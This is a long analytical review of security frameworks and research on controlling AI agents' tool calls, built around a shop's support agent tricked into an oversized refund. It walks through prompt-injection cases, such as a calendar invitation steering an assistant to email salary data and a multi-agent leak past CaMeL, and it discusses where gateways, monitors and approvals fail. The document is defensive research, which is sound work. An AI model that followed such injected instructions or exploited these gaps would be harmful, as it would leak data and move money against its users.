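Default-deny helps with tools that nobody thought about. If another team connects a tool that edits bank details, the support agent can't use it until someone writes a rule. Default-deny helps much less with the refund tool, because the agent needs that tool and the shop must already have a rule allowing it. If the rule says only that the support agent may call `refund`, default-deny lets the 1,900 dollars through. Help Net Security describes default-deny as the piece that still works when the others fail, but this is true of the refund only if the rule includes the amount.

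The chapter also recommends that data systems limit each query to what the user may see, before any results reach the model, so that an agent can't fetch a record its user couldn't open in the normal application. It adds that high-impact actions should go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended when the system is highly confident.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also advise against giving one agent access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content at the same time. The shop's support agent has all three, since it looks up addresses, sends email and reads whatever customers write. The shop could split the work between two agents. One would read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a type of complaint, and the other would handle the customer's data without seeing the email. This would mainly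 reduce the risk of a data leak, but a form with a false amount could still cause an overpayment.

AWS made a related argument to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had asked the industry in January 2026 how to secure agents. AWS proposed a "security box" of deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning. Every interaction the agent has with the outside world passes through it. AWS expects people to make the final decision on financial transactions at first. The organization records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then relaxes approval for the types of operation where the record is good. For the shop, a year of sound decisions on refunds under 50 dollars could justify paying those automatically, but would be little evidence for doing the same with refunds of 1,900 dollars.

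AWS is also less absolute than the SANS chapter. It expects that specialized agents might replace some of the deterministic constraints once enough experience and evaluation support the change.

The industry documents aren't fully independent of each other. Riggs Goodman III of Amazon co-wrote AWS's post on its NIST response and contributed to the Coalition for Secure AI paper. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

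### A gateway that issues the token

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect sign-in standard, answered the same NIST request on 6 March 2026 with its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*. The response comes from a group that studies threats to agent identity, and it is not binding.

It favours a gateway that, before each call, validates the agent's identity, verifies the tool's address and issues a token with only the privileges that operation needs. The token works only at that tool and for a short time, and the agent can't renew it without a new evaluation. The agent holds no lasting credential for the refund tool, so an attacker can't find one in a log.

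The Foundation wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes. Its members have seen production systems storing tokens that last four months. But an agent could still issue a bad refund with a two-minute token, and the submission doesn't discuss limits on amounts. The shop would have to add its 200-dollar limit to the token, as in the coalition's design, or to the gateway's rules.

The Foundation reaches a different conclusion from the agencies about human approval. It shares NIST's concern about approval fatigue, since an agent may perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a session. It prefers that people set policies in advance and that the authorization system enforce them. These policies cover what an agent may do, which resources it may use and when it must pause. A person still approves the exceptional refund, but the shop relies mainly on the rule written beforehand.

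The submission describes what a gateway can miss. If a connection starts as ordinary web traffic and switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way messages, inspection tools designed for web requests can no longer read the contents. Tool servers on a user's own machine typically have no authorization server, so the organization has to maintain a list of permitted programs or depend on users who approve requests without reading them.

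It also raises a problem that remains wherever the check is placed. An agent in a Slack channel might serve twelve people with different permissions, and existing frameworks have no way to represent whose permissions apply. A policy engine could use only the permissions that all twelve share, or every permission that any of them has, but someone has to choose between these rules before any component can enforce one.

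The OpenID Foundation recommends its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to distribute signed information about which token issuers and tools to trust. This would be useful at admission. The Foundation acknowledges that the standard doesn't address prompt injection or replace the components that decide whether to allow a tool call and enforce that decision.

### What MCP requires when an agent makes a call

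MCP divides the duties for a tool call unevenly between the tool server and the client, which is part of the agent runtime.

| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Tool server | MUST |
| Control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs | Tool server | MUST |
| Confirm that an access token is meant for this server | Tool server | MUST, where the server uses MCP authorization |
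| State the protocol version and the client's capabilities in every request | Client | MUST |
| Let a person deny a tool call | Agent runtime | SHOULD |
| Show the model errors it can correct, such as a value out of range | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the model errors in the structure of the request | Client | MAY |
| Use MCP's authorization mechanism | Client and tool server | Optional |

The Model Context Protocol's consent requirement is weak because the protocol lets the model find and call tools by itself. It describes these tools as "model-controlled".

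The two server duties that could stop the refund, input validation and access control, still depend on the shop to supply the 200-dollar limit.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version removed protocol-level sessions and the opening handshake, so each request now includes the information needed to interpret it. This fits the agencies' advice to decide on every request. But a server can no longer count refunds by protocol session, so to catch ten refunds of 190 dollars, it has to keep a total by order number or account.

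A server that needs to link several calls can issue a handle, a reference that the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The model writes the tool arguments, so an injected instruction could lead it to send a handle for another customer's case. The server should treat the handle as untrusted input and check that the caller is allowed to use it.

The July version brings authorization closer to ordinary OAuth and OpenID Connect deployments, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. This partly addresses a complaint in the OpenID Foundation submission, written four months earlier, that systems receiving MCP calls couldn't distinguish the user from the agent. The change covers the connection between the client and the tool server, but the payment system behind that server still relies on the server to identify whom it is acting for.

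The same version deprecates MCP's built-in logging feature. The Agentic AI Foundation says the feature will keep working for at least twelve months, and advises developers to send logs to a program's standard error output or to OpenTelemetry instead. Both carry whatever the developer chooses to record, so the shop has to specify what to log. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the decision and the reason for it, and the policy version. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance adds that agents should run where they cannot write to the logs, and that a person should approve any request to delete logs.

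## On what do the frameworks agree, and where do they part?

Every framework that discusses the model's own judgement treats it as too weak to decide on the 1,900-dollar refund by itself. The frameworks differ on which component should decide instead, mostly because they cover different parts of the system. On a few points, though, a shop can't follow all their instructions at once.

### Eleven frameworks, nine positions

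The comparison has eleven rows. The first combines two general NIST texts, SP 800-53 and SP 800-207, and the second NIST's two 2026 posts on agent identity. The third is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains the October practices for AI laboratories. OWASP's row covers its 2025 and 2026 entries on excessive agency. OWASP's agentic list has no row because most detailed accounts of its measures come from companies that sell products for them.

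| Framework | Date | Status | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST general controls | 2020 | Final | SP 800-53 binds where a law, a contract or internal policy requires it |
| NIST identity posts | August and October 2026 | Interim, before a practice guide | Voluntary |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | October 2026 | Final, version 1.0 | Voluntary |
| OWASP on excessive agency | 2025 and 2026 editions | Final | Voluntary |
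| Agent Control Standard | May 2026 | Early release, version 0.1.0 | Binds products that claim conformity |
| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | June 2026 | Draft, in public preview | Binds products that claim conformity |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Final | Voluntary |
| Coalition for Secure AI | March 2026 | Final, version 1.0 | Binds organizations that adopt it |
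| SANS Institute and AWS | 2026 | Final | Voluntary |
| OpenID Foundation | March 2026 | Final, as a comment to NIST | None |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | July 2026 | Final | Binds software that claims conformity |

The marks in the next table follow the wording of each text, whatever its legal force, so a voluntary specification can still "require" something.

- **required**: anyone who follows the text must have a control at this position
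- **recommended**: the authors advise a control there
- **mentioned**: the authors name the position without asking for a control, offer one as an option, call the position inadequate by itself, or ask for a control that could go in several places
- **absent**: the text, or the published account of it, contains no advice on the position

| Framework | Admission | Model | Runtime | Gateway | Credential issuer | Tool server | Downstream system | Sandbox | Person |
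|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST general controls | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | absent |
| NIST identity posts | absent | mentioned | recommended | mentioned | recommended | mentioned | mentioned | recommended | recommended |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | recommended | recommended | absent | absent | recommended | absent |
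| OWASP on excessive agency | recommended | mentioned | recommended | mentioned | recommended | recommended | recommended | absent | recommended |
| Agent Control Standard | mentioned | absent | required | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | mentioned |
| Microsoft's specification | mentioned | mentioned | required | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | mentioned |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | recommended | recommended | recommended | mentioned | recommended | mentioned | mentioned | recommended | recommended |
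| Coalition for Secure AI | absent | mentioned | required | required | required | required | required | absent | mentioned |
| SANS Institute and AWS | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned | recommended | absent | recommended |
| OpenID Foundation | mentioned | absent | absent | recommended | recommended | mentioned | absent | absent | mentioned |
| MCP | mentioned | absent | recommended | mentioned | mentioned | required | absent | absent | recommended |

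SP 800-53 is the framework most likely to become compulsory, but its row contains no "required" entries. Its AC-3 control obliges an organization to enforce the limits it has approved, and lets the organization choose which component enforces them. All the "required" entries come from frameworks that bind only those who adopt them. No framework requires a control at admission, in the model, in the sandbox or by a person.

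Seven frameworks recommend or require a control at the runtime, more than at any other place. This is weak evidence that the runtime is the best place, because two of the seven are specifications for runtimes and NIST doesn't list what its hardened harness should check.

Some rows marked "voluntary" may also carry more force than that label suggests. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarize the substantive comments that over 80 organizations and individuals sent when NIST asked how to secure agents. They expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to be used in federal purchasing and insurance. They cite no case in which this has happened with agents, but if they are right, a business that ignored the voluntary advice could have to justify that decision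 in court.

### The refund under each framework

Suppose the shop follows one framework at a time, and the support agent asks to refund 1,900 dollars.

| Framework | Where the refund stops | Rule | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST general controls | Wherever the shop applies AC-3 | The approved limit of 200 dollars | The approved limit and the setting that enforces it |
| NIST identity posts | Tool server, if it reads the limit in the token | A maximum amount in the authorization request | The token's terms and a log the agent can't alter |
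| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Nowhere | None, since the payment service is an allowed destination | The gateway's record of the connection |
| OWASP on excessive agency | Payment system | A policy applied to every request | The parameters, the decision and a short reason |
| Agent Control Standard | Runtime | The Guardian's "deny" | A chained session record, with a hash of the request under ACS-Audit |
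| Microsoft's specification | Runtime | `amount <= 200` in the policy file | The policy and its input, which the auditor can run again |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | At the approval step, if a person refuses | The shop classes refunds above 200 dollars as high-impact | The approval and a readable log of tool use |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Gateway, tool server or payment system | A condition on the amount | The agent, the person it acted for, the decision and the policy version |
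| SANS Institute and AWS | Where the agent invokes the tool, if the rule includes the amount | Default-deny, with refunds allowed up to 200 dollars | The rules in force |
| OpenID Foundation | Gateway, if its rules include the amount | No token for a refund above 200 dollars | The gateway's rule and any token it issued |
| MCP | Tool server | A maximum of 200 in the input schema | The schema and whatever the developer logged |

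Every framework that offers a way to stop the refund leaves the shop to supply the number 200. The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to supplying the rest of the rule, because its invoice example already includes a condition on the amount.

Only the Five Eyes row depends on a person making the right decision. The shop could add a fixed rule under the agencies' advice on API-level policies, but under their advice on high-impact actions, the refund only needs approval from a member of staff. If that person approves it, the shop loses the money despite having followed the advice.

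The frameworks use similar language about logging, but the evidence they would give an auditor varies more than that language suggests. To establish that a check on payments works, an auditor needs the amount requested, the limit at the time and the decision. A gateway's record of a connection to the payment service contains none of these. Microsoft's design allows the strongest test, because the auditor can run the same input through the same policy and see whether the policy still denies it. This tests only the policy, so the auditor would also have to confirm with the payment system that no money was sent.

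### How far the agreements go

The agreement about the model extends beyond these eleven texts. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, CrowdStrike, Elastic, Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum all told NIST that agents need at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. CrowdStrike and Elastic have a commercial reason to say so because they sell security software. The Frontier Model Forum's support carries more weight because it represents developers of leading models, who would benefit if a well-trained model counted as a sufficient safeguard.

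The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still recommend training models on simulated attacks and filtering their inputs for injected prompts, as layers alongside the checks elsewhere. None of the frameworks advises a shop to drop these measures, but they object to relying on them to stop the refund.

The frameworks that deal with credentials all call for narrow, short-lived ones, but they differ on when credentials should expire. The OpenID Foundation wants most tokens to expire within minutes. The Five Eyes agencies say credentials should expire when the job is complete, and that extra rights granted for a sub-task should end with that sub-task. For a refund that takes two seconds, the two rules give the same result. If the agent has to wait three days for the customer to send a photograph of a damaged parcel, the agencies' rule could leave a token valid for all three days, while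 the Foundation's would make the agent request a new one. The Foundation's rule is safer here, because the gateway would check the order again before the payment.

The Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's specification contain no comparable advice on token lifetimes because they cover a different component, so the omission is not an objection to short-lived credentials.

Logging has the widest support, but the frameworks agree least on its details. NIST wants a record that the agent can't alter, the Coalition for Secure AI wants the record to include the policy version, and the Agent Control Standard treats a hash of the request as optional. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends monitoring the agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions, though it acknowledges that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs that make useful signals hard to find. OWASP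 warns that this reasoning may not reflect what the model computed. Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all told NIST that standards for logging agents are underdeveloped, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

Even a complete log can be misleading. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions and approves payments. Detection is delayed because a trusted agent did make the payments, so the log entries look legitimate. The shop's log would have the same weakness if it recorded only that the support agent had paid 1,900 dollars. Also recording the source of the request, such as the customer's email, would give an investigator somewhere to start.

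### Which differences are conflicts?

Many of the differences between the frameworks don't prevent an organization from following them together. Some frameworks emphasize different controls, which it can combine, and others cover different subjects.

| Difference | Classification |
|---|---|
| Whether a call proceeds when the checking component doesn't answer | Conflict |
| Whether a model can make the final decision | Conflict |
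| Whether a person approves every transfer of data out of the network | Conflict |
| Whether to check in the downstream system, the gateway or the runtime | Compatible |
| Whether to check each call or a sequence | Compatible, but someone has to keep the history |
| Whether to control credentials or arguments | Scope |
| Whether the advice is for laboratories or for deployed applications | Scope |
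| Whether the risks are those of language models or of agents | Scope |

The frameworks conflict most clearly over what should happen to a tool call during an outage. The Agent Control Standard lets the call proceed by default, while Microsoft's engine denies it and the Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways for highly capable agents to do the same. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also favours stopping, since it recommends that agents refer uncertain cases to a person. The shop can avoid the conflict if someone notices the Agent Control Standard's default and changes it to refuse payments during an outage.

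The October practices differ from the other frameworks in scope. A laboratory that trains or evaluates agents on long tasks with little human supervision mainly needs to keep those agents from reaching outside systems, so allowlists and a monitored gateway are sensible priorities. These priorities don't mean that NIST, NSA and CISA reject checks on amounts.

The frameworks also differ in scope. Guidance issued by the Five Eyes agencies in May recommends both OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for analysing threats to agents. But it warns that both concentrate on weaknesses of the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. The guidance also includes OWASP's agentic list among its further resources, so the warning applies to using the older list alone.

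### Downstream system, gateway or runtime

The downstream system is the best place to enforce the fixed limit, because every refund has to pass through it, including one from an agent that has bypassed the gateway. However, the downstream system lacks context.

OWASP's advice to put authorization in the payment system also assumes that the shop can change that system. Many shops rent theirs from a provider, and if the provider doesn't offer per-account limits, the shop has to enforce the rule elsewhere. A gateway is then the natural choice, if it holds the only credential the provider accepts. It can also apply one policy to many agents and tools, which suits a company whose teams build agents separately. But it can't check traffic that doesn't pass through it or messages it can't read.

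The runtime has context that the payment system lacks, but it depends most on the software around the model working correctly, as the faulty NVIDIA adapter showed.

These arguments support a division of labour, with the 200-dollar cap in the payment system and the comparison with the email in the runtime.

Commercial interest also affects the debate. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that a standard that adopts one architecture favours companies whose products already fit it. They don't think capture by one company is a major problem for now, because the comments came from firms at many layers and no layer is concentrated enough for one firm to set the terms. They see more risk in the standards process, where every competitor has to build to the winning design. Buyers should therefore expect gateway vendors to recommend gateways, and should ask what happens to calls that don't go through one.

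### Rules and judging models

The Agent Control Standard permits a language model to act as the Guardian, but an organization that used one this way would not follow NIST's tenet that decisions be deterministic.

The Five Eyes agencies also conflict with NIST. They recommend having a second agent check tasks against policy and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they recommend a person's approval in addition to the agents' consensus. If the shop treated a 150-dollar refund as moderate stakes, agents could make the final decision on it.

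The case for having models judge tool calls is that no simple rule can establish whether a customer deserves 150 dollars. Several models may also catch a mistake that one misses, but this works best if their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when they all read the same email and may share the same underlying model.

A shop can satisfy both sides if it lets the models tighten the fixed rules but not loosen them. Some undeserved refunds of 150 dollars will still get through, but the shop accepted that loss when it set its limit at 200 dollars.

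### Approval by a person

Support for human approval is broad. July advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeats the recommendation for high-impact or sensitive actions. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all told NIST in their comments that oversight should increase with the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

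NIST and the OpenID Foundation object mainly to the number of approval requests, which they worry will cause fatigue. Neither wants to abolish approval, so their concern is compatible with Docusign's checkpoint on a million-dollar contract.

The conflict arises over common actions that can occasionally do great harm, such as the network egress that the Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve. Their advice to classify actions by impact suggests a compromise for email. Replies to the address from which the case was opened could go out automatically, while a message to a new address, or one with an attachment from the customer database, would wait for approval.

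The shop also has to decide what staff see before they approve. They are likely to approve quickly if the screen shows only "Refund order A-1047?" Showing them the 1,900-dollar amount, the 200-dollar limit and the customer's actual request gives them a reason to refuse.

### One call or a sequence

A check on a single call is easier to build and audit. It needs only the call, the caller and the rule, and it can run at almost any position. The Five Eyes agencies favour a fresh decision for each request because an old permission may no longer be right.

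But they also warn that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated, so that small errors grow into large ones, and they consider it insufficient to analyse a system one component at a time. Ten refunds of 190 dollars each pass a 200-dollar check on single calls and cost the shop 1,900 dollars. If *R* is the amount already refunded on the order and *a* is the new amount, the shop needs this rule:

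*R* + *a* ≤ 200

The first refund passes because 0 + 190 is below the limit, but the second fails because 190 + 190 is 380, which is above it. The rule is still deterministic and still runs on each call, so it doesn't conflict with NIST's tenets or the agencies' advice, though it does need a reliable value for *R*.

If the agent sends two refunds at the same moment, a policy engine may evaluate both before either payment appears in the records. It would then use *R* = 0 for both and allow them. To prevent this, a component has to reserve the first 190 dollars as part of the decision, before it considers the second request. The payment system can do this in its own ledger, but Microsoft's engine can't do it alone because it is stateless.

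Other sequences of calls have no total to compare. Looking up a customer's address and then sending an email is dangerous only if the address goes to the wrong person. Microsoft's labels and the Coalition for Secure AI's "tainted" mark both carry a warning from the first call to the second. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance goes further and recommends automatic restrictions on agents' permissions and trust scores that fall after an agent behaves unusually. If a check uses such a score, a refund that passes in the morning can fail in the afternoon. An auditor can explain the difference only if the log includes the score at each decision.

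### What the crosswalks cover

A crosswalk links the entries in one framework to those in another, so an organization can see which requirements overlap. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including texts from NIST and ISO, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. An organization that already follows SP 800-53 can use it to find controls relevant to an OWASP risk.

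An organization that arrives at AC-3 by following a link from a risk to a control still has to choose which component will enforce it, because the link doesn't specify where the control should operate.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) is a more useful crosswalk for finding omissions. It compares OWASP's agentic list in both directions with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. They include agent identity, runtime containment, supply-chain attestation and schema controls, which correspond roughly to the credential issuer, the runtime and sandbox, admission and the tool server, respectively. A supplier could therefore meet AIUC-1 and still have weak controls at several points on the refund's path, so a buyer should ask about those areas separately.

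According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, commenters most often asked NIST for additions to existing frameworks. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project would provide them, drawing also on NIST's texts about secure development and attacks on machine learning. Unlike a crosswalk, an overlay could name the component that enforces a control.

Companies also map their own products to official texts, and these mappings need more caution. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* (2026) compares its Agent Governance Toolkit with the questions in NIST's request for information, giving 8 answers of "yes", 15 of "partial" and 2 of "gap". Microsoft produced the document in March through an automated search of the toolkit's files and says it is neither a certification nor an outside audit. A "yes" means the search found relevant code or documentation. Microsoft acknowledges that the search didn't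 test how the software behaves when running, so the shop would still have to send its test refund of 201 dollars.

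## What can a check at each position stop, and what does it miss?

No single position catches every harmful tool call, and researchers have tested some positions much more than others. Checks in the agent runtime have cut the success rate of prompt injection to a few percent or less on standard tests. The case for gateways, narrow credentials and limits in the payment system rests mainly on reasoning about what information is available at each position.

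The systems that Zhou and Zhang review show that where a check is placed limits what it can detect and block. Some systems check calls inside the agent's software. Others intercept a browser's web requests or confine the process in which a tool server runs, so they can catch actions that never appear as tool calls. But then someone has to work out which web request pays a refund, for example, and if they get that wrong, the check can apply its rule correctly to the wrong action.

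### One attack at nine positions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces one attack through several possible checks. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant takes this as an instruction and tries to look up the salary and email it.

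The table applies the attack to all nine positions. The rows for the runtime, gateway and tool server broadly follow Surapani and colleagues, and the other rows are inferences.

| Position | How it could stop the email | When it would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The assistant has no email or salary tool | The assistant needs email for other tasks |
| Model | It ignores the sentence in the invitation | It treats the sentence as an instruction |
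| Agent runtime | It traces the address back to the invitation | A second agent calls the email tool by another route |
| Gateway | It refuses outside recipients | The user's work requires outside email |
| Credential issuer | The token allows only reading the calendar | The token also covers email |
| Tool server | It checks the recipient against a list | The list allows any address |
| Downstream system | The salary system refuses the assistant's account | The account has the user's full access |
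| Execution environment | It blocks connections to unknown servers | The email leaves through the approved mail service |
| Human approver | The user sees the address and refuses | The prompt only asks "Send email?" |

The runtime has the best information in this case. It has the user's request, which was only for a summary, and if it tracks where text came from, it also has a record that the address came from an invitation. Those two facts justify refusing the email, even if the runtime doesn't recognize the sentence as an attack. However, the runtime can't refuse a call that reaches the mail service another way. A check at the mail service can, but it can base its decision only on a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this one through.

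Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off between context and control across the six placements they compare, which is why they recommend several layers. Their trace is a worked example, so it doesn't show how often each layer would succeed.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for an MCP gateway, makes the gateway harder to bypass by having tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity. This protection therefore depends on how the organization configures its tool servers.

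### Harmless calls that do harm together

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a confidential price list and email customers. A check on the email receives the recipient and the text, but no indication that the text came from the price list. The check needs a record of what the agent has read to refuse the email reliably.

Some evidence suggests that such combinations matter in real software. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 required more than one tool. However, the study's software was designed to look for multi-tool faults, so a neutral search would probably find a smaller share of them.

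Other sequences do harm through quantity. An agent that may look up any order can look up 5,000 of them, one permitted call at a time. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism, including OAuth, sandboxing and tracking of data flows, with seven requirements for authorizing agents. Limiting how much information an agent may accumulate relative to its task was the only requirement that no family fully met. The shop can add up refunds in dollars, but it has no comparable unit for adding up a customer's address, order history and complaint.

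Retries are also hard to handle. Suppose a 190-dollar refund times out, and the agent can't tell whether the customer received the money. If the agent repeats the request with the same identifier, the payment system can detect the duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for instance by splitting the request, and the new requests won't share the old identifier. Two refunds of 95 dollars could then look like new payments. Withdrawing the agent's permission would block further attempts but wouldn't show whether the first one succeeded. The payment system should therefore keep the original 190 dollars reserved until it confirms whether the first refund went through.

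A check on calls also can't tell whether the agent needed to make them. If the agent can answer a question about a late parcel from one order record, it has no good reason to send the customer's whole history to an outside analysis service, even if the shop permits both. Zhou and Zhang want agents to look first for a plan π that satisfies

*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and *G* is the set the agent already has. If several adequate plans fit, the choice should take into account how much data each one exposes. This makes planning part of least privilege, because a permission can be essential to a plan that was itself unnecessary.

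### Combining the tools' policies

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft address the file-and-email problem by checking which tools an agent may use together. Before the session starts, their system combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and rejects the whole set if the policies conflict. During the session, it tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.

Each tool's policy states which SP 800-53 controls apply, how sensitive its data is, whether that data must stay inside the organization, which way data flows, which network zones the tool may run in, and how long a session may last. The system combines the tools' policies by taking the strictest value for each item, so adding a tool can tighten the session's rules but never relax them. For example, if one tool handles public data and another handles confidential data, the whole session counts as confidential.

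The system has to check the whole set of tools together because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run only in network zones A and B, another only in B and C, and a third only in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

To test the first stage, Schneider and colleagues built a catalogue of 32 tools. Ten were common organizational tools, such as a database query and a Slack messenger, and the other 22 mirrored those of a working coding agent. They assigned the tools to 16 policies, which drew on 11 controls from SP 800-53. The controls included AC-4 (information flow) and SC-7 (system boundaries), which the system sets to "deny" by default. A program then went through every pair and triple of policies in two modes.

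| Mode | Pairs blocked | Triples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance (every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 535 of 560 (95.5%) |
| Taint (tools without that clearance may take part, but sensitive data still can't leave) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

These percentages reflect the mix of sensitivity levels in the catalogue more than the strength of the protection. In clearance mode, two policies can be combined only if they have the same sensitivity level. The catalogue has six confidential policies that can be combined with each other, four internal, three public and two restricted, which allows 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 pairs. The sixteenth policy, for email, can't be combined with any other. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a different mix of levels would change the block rates.

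The email result would be a serious problem for the shop, whose support agent has to look up customers and write to them. Both modes would reject that combination if the shop labelled its customer records confidential. Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking legitimate work is the better error, because an organization can correct its policy but can't take back leaked data. They also suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions. That could help the shop, but the sensitivity label has to follow the data into the next session, or splitting the job would remove the warning.

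The second stage updates the session's sensitivity each time the agent opens something:

*C*ₛ ← max(*C*ₛ, *C*ᵣ)

Here *C*ₛ is the highest sensitivity so far and *C*ᵣ is the sensitivity of the new item. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then queries employees' salaries, which raises the session to confidential. When the agent then tries to upload a file to an outside cloud service, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. The block doesn't depend on whether the file contains any salaries, so the system will also stop harmless uploads.

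Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this stage with three such scenarios and no live agent. By the catalogue's labels, the first stage should already have rejected a session with both the salary database and the upload tool. The example explains the runtime rule but doesn't show the two stages working in sequence.

The enumeration has a similar limit. It gives the algorithm's decision for every combination in the catalogue, which makes it more complete than a sample of attacks. But it can't show which combinations an agent would try, how many of the blocked ones were legitimate, or whether the agent could still finish its work. Its results also depend on the labels being right. And since none of the six parts of a policy refers to an amount, the system would treat refunds of $19 and $1,900 alike.

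### Checking each call against the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested Progent, a system that checks individual tool calls, on working agents. It compares each call's tool name and arguments with a set of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, so an agent asked to summarize email may get permission to read messages but not to send them.

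Some tasks need more permissions as they go along, so Progent lets the model propose new rules after each tool result. A program called an SMT solver then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. Progent applies stricter rules automatically, but broader rules need approval. A malicious email might lead the model to request permission to send messages, but the solver would still detect that the request expands the model's permissions.

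The main test used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It measures whether attacks succeed and whether the agent completes the user's task. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
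| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered more with legitimate work. This supports checking arguments as well as tool names. Three classifiers trained to detect prompt injection raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

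The table also gives some evidence of how well the model itself can stop attacks. Without Progent, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted far more attacks than GPT-4o, so better models do reduce the problem. But all of these models are old as of October 2026, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024. The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% may therefore be a poor guide to how much Progent would add to a current model.

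These tests automatically approved every proposed expansion to simulate a user who always clicks "allow". When a careful reviewer examined the rules instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make, which should reduce approval fatigue. But the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and the shop's staff may be less careful when they are busy.

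Many of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Progent can also run as a proxy without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent.

The shop would have to adapt the design because Progent derives its first rules from a trusted user's request, whereas the shop's agent starts work when a customer writes in. If the model wrote the rules from the customer's email, the attacker would help write them. The shop should base the rules on its own instructions and include a fixed limit of 200 dollars.

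### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads emails and documents but can't call tools. The program passes the second model's answers as data, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan.

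In the shop, the planning model might write a program that extracts the order number and amount from an email and then calls the refund tool. An instruction hidden in the email couldn't make this program also send out the customer database. But if the email leads the second model to extract "1,900", the program will request a refund of 1,900 dollars. Separating the two models doesn't limit the amount, but the shop could set its limit in CaMeL, which can enforce policies on the data that goes into each call.

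*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether CaMeL's protection holds when several agents work together. In its demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Three agents used CaMeL, with one reading the database, another coordinating the work and the third sending the message. The third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, because its instructions included text that the first two had treated as untrusted data.

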